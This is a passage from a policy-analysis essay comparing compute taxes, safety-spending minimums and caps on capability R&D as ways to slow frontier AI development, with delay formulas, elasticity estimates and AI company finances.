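In the first column, safety and similar work makes up about 6 percent of all R&D, the same as Anthropic's figure for July. In the second, most of the freed compute goes to customers. A cap on capability work removes the main competing use for the chips but, unlike a safety minimum, does not force a company to do more safety research.

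Disclosures would appear perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Each would also describe about 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability work, picked at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute were mislabeled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project 96 percent of the time. If 2 percent were mislabeled, the chance would be 45 percent for one report and would rise quickly over several, though readers would still have to recognize that a project was mislabeled.

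Companies could make the first disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 law requires, and later ones in financial reports, where false statements carry heavier penalties. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives who must sign such reports to investigate their companies more carefully.

They don't think the basic version could withstand determined cheating, and a real slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They believe extra auditing could keep the error around 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reports using 15 percent for capability R&D might be using 21 percent, two-fifths more than the cap allows. That is a serious overrun, but still far below 66 percent. The same error would be larger than an entire 5 percent safety minimum.

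Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every way of slowing AI needs records of how companies allocate their compute, because a company can always break a rule by using chips that nobody is monitoring. A tax on R&D compute needs these records too, and the database that shows whether a company is under 15 percent would also supply the figures for its tax bill. A government that hasn't decided between a tax and a mandate could therefore begin with the disclosures.

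### When safety research improves capabilities

The most common objection to all of these schemes is that safety and capability research overlap. In 2017, researchers on the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of which behavior was better. The technique was meant to help AI systems do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT. A regulator in 2017 would have had good reason to approve it as safety work.

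Companies will also exploit the ambiguity. China once offered a lower tax rate to companies that spent more than a certain share of their sales on R&D. Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), estimate that relabeled expenses made up about a quarter of the R&D these companies reported. Many of those expenses were for ordinary administration, which is easier to distinguish from research than safety work is from capability work.

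Under the AI Futures Project's publication rule, officials don't have to draw the line between safety and capability research. Companies have much less reason to cheat, since rivals would get the results too, and anyone can spot an obvious violation. Safety research can still speed up the whole field, as the 2017 technique did once everyone could use it. The group allows for this in its projections by assuming that the 25 percent safety share advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute for capability research would. This doubles the effective share for capability research from 5 to 10 percent.

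Having to publish their code also discourages companies from running safety experiments on their best models and methods, which most need study. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's architecture, and ask auditors for further exceptions. Each exception brings back some of the original problem, because a result about a secret architecture may be useful only to the company that owns it. Staff also learn things from failed experiments that published papers don't capture.

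Another approach is to define capability work so broadly that companies gain little by relabeling it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss capability research. They point out that the most robust definition counts everything an AI company does. They still exempt narrow kinds of safety work and product development because those uses of compute are valuable, but would drop the exemptions if auditors couldn't apply them consistently. It hardly matters how jobs that need little compute are classified.

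Under a cap with such a definition, a mixed project counts against the company's allowance for capability research. A company would then do less of the safety research that has commercial side effects, and some of that research is probably among the most useful. Under a safety minimum, a company would choose the same project first. A government that mainly wants a slowdown should therefore prefer the cap, while one that mainly wants more safety research would do better with a published minimum and some tolerance for spillovers.

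### Mandates that wait for a threshold

Under a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, the government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. Incentives would apply only if a company crossed a threshold, and would push compute and skilled staff out of that research and into serving customers, building new applications, making models safer or preparing society for them.

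Until then, companies would pay nothing, and IFP stresses that AI could still improve much faster than it does today. People who doubt that the danger is close can accept the plan because they expect the rule never to apply. IFP wants near-term policies to target only serious and irreversible harms and to avoid putting more cautious companies at a disadvantage. A flat safety share fails the first test because it applies to every frontier developer regardless of risk, but it does well on the second because careless companies have to meet it too.

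IFP leaves the thresholds and incentives to be decided later. Both a tax on the risky research and a credit for safety work would fit the plan, but someone would first have to measure the risk, which raises the same difficulties as it does for risk levies. The government might also notice too late that a company had crossed a threshold.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also favors conditions. He would let the government block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers a cap on R&D compute. This is a change of emphasis for the AI Futures Project, which in August considered a ceiling on assessed risk the best system if a government could run it well. Lifland does support Amodei's related idea of a 60- to 90-day waiting period before a much stronger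 model may help develop the next one.

### How the mandates compare with a tax

The table below applies the main proposals to a company with $10 billion of compute, divided as in Dean and Larsen's no-slowdown example. The company starts with $6.6 billion for capability research and $400 million for safety. The last column shows how much total compute the company would need for capability research to return to $6.6 billion, if its other activities stayed as small as the rule allows.

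| Rule | Left for capability research | Change | Total that restores $6.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallaby's tax on all R&D | $6.4 billion | −4% | $10.3 billion |
| A third of R&D for safety | $4.7 billion | −29% | $12.9 billion |
| 25% of all compute for safety | $4.5 billion | −32% | $12.8 billion |
| Capability research at most 15% | $1.5 billion | −77% | $44 billion |
| 70% for customers and 25% for safety | $0.5 billion | −92% | $132 billion |

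A mandate makes the split predictable, but not the amount of capability research, which grows with the company. This makes it more like a tax than a fixed limit. If a company tripled in size, a 15 percent cap that initially allowed $1.5 billion would allow $4.5 billion, while a fixed limit would stay at $1.5 billion. Regulators also don't have to keep raising the rate as the industry grows, as they would with a tax per operation, although better methods weaken both policies.

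The cost of a safety minimum can be expressed as a tax. If a third of R&D must go to safety, every $2 of capability research requires $1 of safety research. To a company that sees no value in the safety work, this is a 50 percent tax on capability research. Requiring 25 percent of all compute to go to safety is equivalent to a tax of at least 33 percent. Both rates are far above Mallaby's 5 percent. But the money pays for safety research instead of going to the treasury, so the burden is lower for a company that would have wanted some of that research anyway.

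Under a 15 percent cap, the cost of expanding capability research depends on how much revenue a company earns from customers. For each extra dollar of this research, a company at the cap must put about $5.70 of compute to other uses. If serving customers earns back only 80 cents on the dollar, the company loses $1.13 on that compute, equivalent to a 113 percent tax on the extra research. If customers cover the full cost, the implicit tax is zero, and the company can expand its research as quickly as it can sell its services. The cap would therefore be strictest for companies with weak sales.

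## Models of how much a tax would slow progress

How much time a tax would give a government to prepare for more capable AI depends on how strongly developers respond to the higher price and how fast they would have grown without the tax. Frontier developers multiply their compute every year, so even a tax that halves it sets them back only a few months.

### From a tax rate to a delay

Let g be the factor by which developers' compute grows each year without a tax, t the tax rate and e the price elasticity of demand for compute. A tax of 100 percent (t = 1) doubles the price of compute. The tax divides the amount of compute developers buy by (1 + t)^e. If e is 1, a 100 percent tax halves the amount they buy, so they spend the same in total, including the tax, as they would without it.

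The delay is the time it takes to grow back by that factor. In d years compute grows by a factor of g^d, so d has to satisfy g^d = (1 + t)^e. Taking logarithms gives

delay in years = e × ln(1 + t) / ln(g)

If the compute developers use grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months. A 100 percent tax doubles the price of compute, and if the price elasticity of demand is 1, developers buy half as much and reach each level of compute six months later. Under the same assumptions, the 5 percent tax that Sebastian Mallaby proposed would delay them by about 13 days, and a 900 percent tax, which multiplies the price by ten, would delay them by about 20 months.

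Those figures don't account for improvements in algorithms. If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year regardless of the tax, effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows 14-fold a year instead of fourfold. The 100 percent tax still halves effective compute, but developers make up the loss in about three months.

Fourfold annual growth is an approximation. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Spending data suggest a similar rate. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 percent more performance every year. Together, these figures imply that compute grows about sixfold a year at Anthropic and 4.5-fold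 at OpenAI.

The table gives the delay for an elasticity of 1. In the last two columns, algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year regardless of the tax.

| Tax rate | Compute grows 4× | Compute grows 5× | 4×, plus algorithms | 5×, plus algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 days | 11 days | 7 days | 6 days |
| 100% | 6 months | 5.2 months | 3.2 months | 2.9 months |
| 300% | 12 months | 10 months | 6.3 months | 5.8 months |
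| 900% | 20 months | 17 months | 10 months | 10 months |

An elasticity of 0.5 would halve every number in the table. Developers with rich investors and high hopes for their next model may well respond that weakly or even more weakly.

Frontier developers' compute could soon grow more slowly even without a tax, and a tax at the same rate would then delay progress for longer. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Their compute has grown faster than the world's because they have taken a larger share of it, which can't go on for long. If their compute grew fivefold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would double every year, from about a quarter in 2025 to all of it in 2027.

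Developers have also been making their training runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects this lengthening to stop around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Without it, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Larger projects take longer to arrange, and one of Epoch's projections adds a year of lead time for every tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute. If growth fell to 2.5-fold a year, a 100 percent tax would delay progress by nine months.

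The formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same however high the tax goes, and nobody has evidence about that at 900 percent. It also assumes that developers bear the whole tax, but chipmakers may bear some or all of it if supply is fixed. For example, if factories can make only a million AI chips this year and buyers would take all of them at $40,000 each, a tax of $20,000 a chip can leave sales unchanged, with the chipmaker cutting its pre-tax price to $20,000. The tax comes out of the chipmaker's profits, and nobody gets less compute. A tax on research use alone is harder to shift onto chip owners, because they can rent their chips to untaxed customers instead.

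### A constant rate delays progress only once

A constant tax lowers the level of compute but not its growth rate. If developers in the first year of a 100 percent tax are six months behind where they would have been without it, they are still six months behind in the tenth year.

Years ago, a participant in an online forum estimated that a global 100 percent surtax on AI chips would delay human-level AI by only months, because effective compute was doubling more than once a year. The formula supports this estimate. With an elasticity of 1, a 100 percent tax delays progress by exactly one doubling time, which is now between three and six months. Another participant concluded that a real slowdown would need a policy that made the growth curve less steep. A third thought that even a few months would be valuable, which is fair if they come at the right time.

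To keep compute growing more slowly, the government has to keep raising the tax rate. If compute would grow fourfold a year without the tax and the government wants twofold growth, the price including tax has to double every year relative to the price without it, assuming a price elasticity of demand of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, it has to quadruple every year.

| Year | Tax rate if e = 1 | Tax rate if e = 0.5 |
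|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 300% |
| 2 | 300% | 1,500% |
| 3 | 700% | 6,300% |

After three years, compute has grown eightfold instead of 64-fold, so developers are a year and a half behind where they would have been without the tax. By then, seven-eighths of what they spend on compute goes to the treasury if the elasticity e is 1, and 98 percent if e is 0.5. At the measured growth rate of fivefold a year, the tax rates for e = 1 become 150, 525 and about 1,460 percent. A legislature would find it hard to keep voting for increases like these, so the law would need to set the rates in advance.

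A fixed charge per operation would do part of this automatically, because the price of an operation falls by about a third a year. A charge that starts at 100 percent of the price would reach 149 percent after one year, 222 percent after two and 331 percent after three. With an elasticity of 1, it would reduce fourfold growth to about 3.2-fold in the first year and eventually to about 2.7-fold. This is an advantage over a percentage tax for a government that wants a lasting slowdown, though it depends on chips continuing to improve at the recent pace.

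A tax also becomes less of a barrier to any particular model as training costs fall. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year. Because chips are also getting cheaper, the cost of training a model of a given capability falls about 4.5-fold a year. If a company could just afford to train such a model before a 100 percent tax, it could afford to train it with the tax, on the same budget, in less than six months. With a 900 percent tax, it would have to wait about a year and a half.

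### When algorithms depend on compute

The three-month estimate assumes algorithms will improve regardless of what developers do. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a tax that covers experiments should slow algorithmic progress too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the extreme case, in which algorithmic progress depends on compute alone.

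They measure AI progress by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluator METR. It is the length of the software tasks, in the time they take people, that an AI agent completes successfully half the time. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Y is the task length, C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and E is the compute used for experiments. In the first equation, task length depends on effective training compute through some function F. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. More experiments speed up this improvement by an amount that depends on λ, and the higher β is, the harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better.

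When experimental compute grows steadily, algorithms end up growing λ/β times as fast. If training and experiments also keep the same shares of R&D compute, the two equations combine into one:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm, and γ is the percentage by which tasks lengthen when training compute rises by 1 percent and algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95 at OpenAI. With those values, task length doubles roughly every seven months if compute quadruples each year, and about every 14 months if compute doubles each year. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of task length.

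This result requires γ to stay the same as models get larger. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it does because compute and task length both grew at constant rates. They also tested it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, the logarithm of task length should rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation across 30 data points, and 95 percent after a correction for models whose size and amount of training data were badly matched.

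The fit is good, but the evidence is thin. The line flattens for the largest models, and most of the task lengths are estimates from other benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. Other inputs also grew exponentially over the same years, which further weakens the historical argument. OpenAI's staff, for example, grew 1.6-fold a year. When Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the model and assume the number of researchers keeps growing, halving compute growth reduces task-length growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

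The model also changes the estimate for a constant tax. If a 100 percent tax on all R&D compute halves the compute used for both training and experiments, the loss of training compute at first sets developers back about three months. Their algorithms then gradually fall behind as well, and the delay grows to the full six months. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of only months. A tax on final training runs alone would cause little of the added delay from slower algorithmic progress.

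### What 2026 adds to the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In the model, AI agents complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, four years later than if the historical trend had continued. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder tasks because compute growth stays slow, whereas a constant tax would delay easy and hard tasks by the same amount.

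Results from 2026 can't confirm or refute those dates, since the slowdown isn't predicted until about 2028 and developers' spending on compute is still growing three- or fourfold a year. But the results are relevant to the model's underlying assumption, which rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the improved systems do better research, and progress accelerates without more hardware. If AI labor can replace experiments, task length can grow faster than compute allows in the model, and a compute tax delays progress less.

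Some evidence suggests that AI labor already matters. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Epoch AI reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute. The index doesn't measure task lengths, but the change is hard to explain with a model that ties all progress to compute.

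METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. METR had extensive access to the company and estimated that its R&D had accelerated over the past year, with 80 percent of the acceleration due to AI. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires that capabilities progress at least twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and that the cause is plausibly AI rather than extra compute.

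Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disagrees about the cause. Researchers who work faster have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to buy more compute for them. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

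In this formula, halving R&D compute slows software progress by 27 percent if the amount of research labor stays the same. But a 76 percent increase in labor, from people or AI agents, fully offsets this. A company whose AI agents are improving quickly might achieve that increase within a year. If Tadepalli is right, taxing compute is still useful, since adding labor without adding compute has diminishing returns. But the tax would slow progress less than in Whitfill and colleagues' main model, where extra labor achieves nothing.

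### Research that needs little compute

Some important ideas came from small experiments. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett estimated from the original paper how many operations the experiments took and how fast the hardware was. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips.

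Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fit under various caps. About half needed no more operations than training GPT-2, a 2019 model. About half also fit on hardware no faster than eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed hardly any operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and could be tested without training a full model, though some of these needed many chips at once.

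Eight H100s is a very tight limit by current standards. The largest known data center has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, and with an elasticity of 1, it would take a tax of almost 19 million percent to cut a developer with that much compute down to eight. Under any plausible tax, developers could still run the kind of small experiment that produced half of Barnett's list. A tax that exempts small developers wouldn't affect such experiments at universities and startups, and frontier developers can read the results.

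Barnett counts all innovations equally, though, so the half that fit under the caps might account for much more or much less than half of the progress. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that an idea works in large models. The count excludes innovations from closed companies. It also excludes post-training methods, which account for much recent progress. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would have used their compute more carefully, so they might still have developed some of the ideas that exceeded the limit.

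The compute needed to develop new ideas is also growing. Among innovations that needed a meaningful number of operations, the operations needed per innovation rose about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues to 2028, the typical innovation in this group will take about 10²⁴ operations, and the typical hardware will be around a thousand H100s. Ideas that could once be developed on a single machine will then more often need a budget that a tax can affect.

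The delay formula is sensitive to the share of algorithmic progress that depends on compute. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving 3.5-fold, a 100 percent tax delays progress by about three months if none of the algorithmic progress depends on compute, four and a half months if half does, and six months if all does. Barnett's evidence and Whitfill and colleagues' model differ on this share, which changes the estimate by a factor of two at most, while uncertainty about the elasticity could change it by far more.

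### What happens when a tax ends

Many proposals for slowing AI are temporary. When a slowdown ends, the overhang of unused progress can make AI advance unusually fast. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, this happens only if a government suddenly reverses the policy or developers find a way around it, and developers can then largely catch up with where they would have been without it.

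A tax that is repealed at the wrong time can leave society with less time in a dangerous stage of development, when time matters most, and more in the safer period before it. Suppose the stage begins at some level of compute and ends at four times that level. If compute grows fourfold a year, developers pass through the stage in a year. If a 100 percent tax has been in force for some time, they reach it six months late. If the government then repeals the tax just as they arrive, they immediately double their compute, which puts them halfway through the stage. They finish it six months later, on the same date as if there had never been a tax.

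If the tax rate stays the same throughout, developers spend the usual year in the stage. If the government raises the rate fast enough to hold growth to twofold a year, they spend two years there. felipecalerof makes a similar argument about critical windows, the periods when preparation achieves most, and warns that time in such a window also carries risks, such as theft of the models. Extra time in the stage is worth having only if people use it to prepare.

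Phasing the tax out reduces the jump but doesn't remove it. Removing a 100 percent tax evenly over one year would let compute grow eightfold in that year instead of fourfold. Removing it over two years would let compute grow about 5.7-fold a year.

How quickly developers can catch up depends on how the tax affected the supply of chips. Under a tax on research use, developers keep using their chips to serve customers and can switch them back to research almost immediately. A tax on all AI chips would lead companies to build fewer data centers, which take about two years to build at gigawatt scale. The broader tax therefore leaves a smaller overhang but does more harm to ordinary uses of AI.

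felipecalerof adds that a long slowdown could shrink the overhang in another way. Chipmakers improve their products partly through experience and large-scale production, so years of weaker demand would slow the hardware too. But AI companies are already short of compute, and a tax might only shorten the queue for chips without reducing the number that factories sell. In that case hardware would keep improving at its usual pace, and the overhang would keep growing.

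### The tax rate for a year's delay

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that their 15 percent cap on capability R&D would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

To delay progress by a year, a tax has to raise the price including tax by a factor of g^(1/e). The table gives the tax rates this requires. The rows where algorithms depend on compute assume that the tax applies to experiments as well as training, and that it has been in place long enough for algorithms to fall behind where they would have been without it.

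| Algorithms | Elasticity | Compute grows 4× | Compute grows 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on compute | 1 | 300% | 400% |
| Depend on compute | 0.5 | 1,500% | 2,400% |
| Improve 3.5× a year regardless | 1 | 1,300% | 1,650% |
| Improve 3.5× a year regardless | 0.5 | 19,500% | 30,500% |

In Dean and Larsen's example, capability research uses 66 percent of a company's compute before the cap, so the cap reduces it by a factor of 4.4. With an elasticity of 1, a 340 percent tax would have the same effect. If algorithms depend on compute, the formula gives a delay of about 13 months with fourfold growth and 11 months with fivefold growth, very close to their estimate. The match may be partly luck, since they are forecasting a period in which AI systems do much of the research and the old trends may not hold.

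The delay formula could underestimate the effect of a tax during an intelligence explosion. It assumes that developers grow back to their old level of compute, but the explosion might last only a year or so, too short to build many new data centers. With the stock of chips nearly fixed, less research compute would make the whole explosion take longer. In the formula that Tadepalli uses, a 4.4-fold cut in research compute makes a year of software progress take almost two years if research labor is unaffected. AIs that do research run on the same chips as the experiments, so a tax that covered both would reduce labor too. If AIs did all the research and their labor fell in proportion to compute, the year of progress would take more than four years.

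A deployment lag lets only older models help with AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate Dean and Larsen's cap as about equal to a lag or slightly better, because the cap slows progress immediately, while the lag's benefits build up over the long term. Ideally they would combine the two. The AI Futures Project notes that a lag has its largest effect when AI is improving fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind the frontier. A constant tax does not have a larger effect when AI improves faster, and the first formula gives a shorter delay the faster compute grows.

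The effect of a tax also depends on how much developers are willing to pay, and an intelligence explosion would make research compute more valuable to them than ever. If their elasticity of demand fell from 1 to 0.5 when the explosion began, the tax rate needed for the same 4.4-fold cut would rise from 340 percent to more than 1,800 percent.

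## How AI companies have responded to the cost of compute

A government would need a tax of 100 percent to halve the compute that developers buy if their price elasticity of demand is 1, and 300 percent if it is 0.5. Nobody knows which elasticity is closer to the truth. Economists have estimated how customers respond to the price of tokens, but no one seems to have published a similar estimate for AI chips or for the compute that frontier developers use in research.

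Market prices alone can't show how strongly AI companies respond to the cost of compute. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, and OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If falling prices explained all of that growth, the price elasticity of demand would be about 5.3. But between October 2025 and March 2026, the rental price of a common AI chip rose by almost 40 percent and developers kept expanding. The same reasoning would imply that higher prices make developers buy more. In both periods, demand was also being driven by improving models, paying customers and money from investors.

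### How customers respond to token prices

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) measures how use of AI models varies with price, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes programmers' requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often sell access to the same open model, one that anyone can download and run. Comparing these companies on the same day holds the quality of the model constant. A price 1 percent higher goes with 1.11 percent fewer tokens, with a margin of error from about 0.7 to 1.5 percent. Comparing different models gives 0.55 percent, but that figure is misleading because better models both cost more and attract more use.

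Even an elasticity of 1.11 is too high for predicting the effect of a tax. A company that raises its price by 10 percent loses about 10 percent of its tokens, but many of them go to a rival that runs the same model, and a tax would raise the rival's price too. OpenRouter's software also steers some requests to cheaper companies. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the whole market's short-run elasticity is substantially smaller. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also finds that overall demand is inelastic, although hobbyists are very sensitive to price and businesses with critical tasks are not.

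The response could be larger in the long run, because companies take time to decide whether to build AI into their work. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, and token use grew enormously. Yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed in 2025, because they moved to better models instead of paying less for the same quality.

The estimate also leaves out the frontier models that matter most here. Their developers keep most of them closed and rarely change a model's price after launch, so there is little price variation to study. Developers do compete on price in other ways. Fortune (2026) reports that the average price customers actually paid fell by 38 percent at OpenAI and 22 percent at Anthropic in the weeks after August 1, 2026, while OpenAI's share of tokens grew.

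These figures describe customers, who buy a model's answers. A developer buys research compute hoping to build a better model that will earn money later, so the elasticity of its demand could be quite different. Customer demand affects research only through the revenue it brings in.

### What developers gave up when compute ran short

Chip rental prices are closer to what developers pay. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) tracks the price of a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100 chip, which rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By then customers had booked all the capacity due to open before late summer. Some customers renewed contracts on old chips at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, although most observers had expected those chips to lose value quickly. In mid-October 2026, H100 transactions averaged $2.74 an hour, while advertised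 rates averaged $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

Rental prices rose faster for newer chips. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reported that the price of renting Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months that spring. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the price of one Blackwell model, the B200, at $9.52 in late November. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but prices clearly rose.

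According to SemiAnalysis, chip rents could for now rise a long way before customers cut back, because AI tools return perhaps five to ten times what they cost. That estimate describes the average use of AI, but a tax first eliminates the least valuable uses. SemiAnalysis also helps arrange chip rentals. The one-year contracts it tracks mostly reflect demand from smaller AI companies and demand the largest buyers can't meet elsewhere, whereas frontier developers usually sign for four or five years.

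Frontier developers' behavior during the shortage suggests they will pay a great deal for compute. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center belonging to its rival xAI, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the price may include a large premium. The deal is also the closest example of a frontier developer cutting back because of price, since xAI gave up chips it could have used itself. But xAI was greatly expanding Colossus 2 at the time, so it may not have reduced its research.

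Developers also rationed their compute. Anthropic changed its subscriptions so that users reached their limits faster at peak hours, and it blocked some outside tools from its flat-rate plans. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while demand for its coding assistant rose sharply (Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*). Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, spoke of "very tough trades" and of projects the company was not pursuing because it lacked compute.

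Most of the publicly visible cuts affected customers. If a tax on all compute worked the same way, developers would drop their least profitable products before their experiments, and research would slow by less than total compute use would fall. This evidence is one-sided, though, because the public notices when a company closes an app but not when it cancels an experiment. Friar's remark could refer to closed products or to canceled experiments.

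### What a tax would cost the developers

Anthropic took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had made an operating profit the quarter before. The company evidently chose to pay high prices and lose money rather than wait for cheaper compute. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, so it is a poor measure of what the company can spend.

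OpenAI is less able to pay from its own income. Its revenue was nearly $7 billion in the second quarter, and its operating loss, including the cost of paying staff in shares, grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. Revenue has since risen, to an annual rate of more than $40 billion in August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $12.5 billion a quarter.

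The table shows what a tax on all compute would cost each company per quarter if the company bought as much compute as before and bore the whole tax itself.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $17 billion | Nearly $7 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Spending on compute | Nearly $10 billion | About $12.5 billion |
| Cost of a 5% tax | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
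| Cost of a 100% tax | $10 billion | $12.5 billion |

A 5 percent tax would nearly double Anthropic's operating loss but would equal only 3 percent of its revenue, which had grown by 47 percent in one quarter. Neither company could pay a 100 percent tax without raising far more money or buying less compute.

The largest technology companies are in a stronger position. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that Amazon plans about $220 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is as much as $740 billion, though not all of it goes to AI. Spending by the big cloud companies has grown by about 70 percent a year, which is equivalent to 5 percent about every five weeks.

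A company that buys compute with its own profits can keep buying as long as the compute seems worth the price, but one that depends on outside capital may also be limited by how much investors will provide. If such a company has already raised all it can, its compute budget is fixed, and a 100 percent tax halves the amount of compute it can buy, which is an elasticity of 1. A company with spare cash and a fixed research plan would pay more for the same compute, so its elasticity would be close to zero. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore respond more strongly to a tax than Google or Meta.

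Investors have so far not set a tight limit on spending on compute. Epoch AI traced $34.5 billion of debt that pays for Google-designed chips leased to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75 percent interest on $24 billion of this protected debt, but wanted 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not protect and that is repaid last in a default. Paying the higher rate on the $24 billion would add $660 million a year in interest. A 5 percent tax on equipment worth $34.5 billion would cost about $1.7 billion, so losing Broadcom's support could cost Anthropic as much as the tax within three years.

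Broadcom backs the debt to sell more chips. If a tax greatly reduced its profit on each chip, Broadcom would have less reason to take that risk, and developers could find it harder to borrow even if chip prices had not changed.

Even cash-rich companies are somewhat exposed to the cost of compute. According to Epoch AI, capital spending already takes most of the big cloud companies' operating profits. Google also rents about half of its AI compute to outsiders or uses it to serve cloud customers, so each extra chip for its own researchers costs it sales, and a tax on research would add to that cost.

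### Why the first year's response would be small

Developers have already promised to pay for much of the compute they will use over the next few years. Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments and expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The commitments, which are mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal about 22 years of compute spending at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic paid them evenly over ten years, it would owe more than twice its current compute bill each year.

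Suppose a developer has leased a chip for five years at $2 an hour and owes the rent whether or not it uses the chip. The government then adds a tax of $2 for each hour of use. A developer that had not yet signed a lease would do so only if an hour of compute were worth at least $4 to it. The developer with the lease will keep using the chip as long as an hour is worth more than $2, because switching the chip off saves the tax but not the rent.

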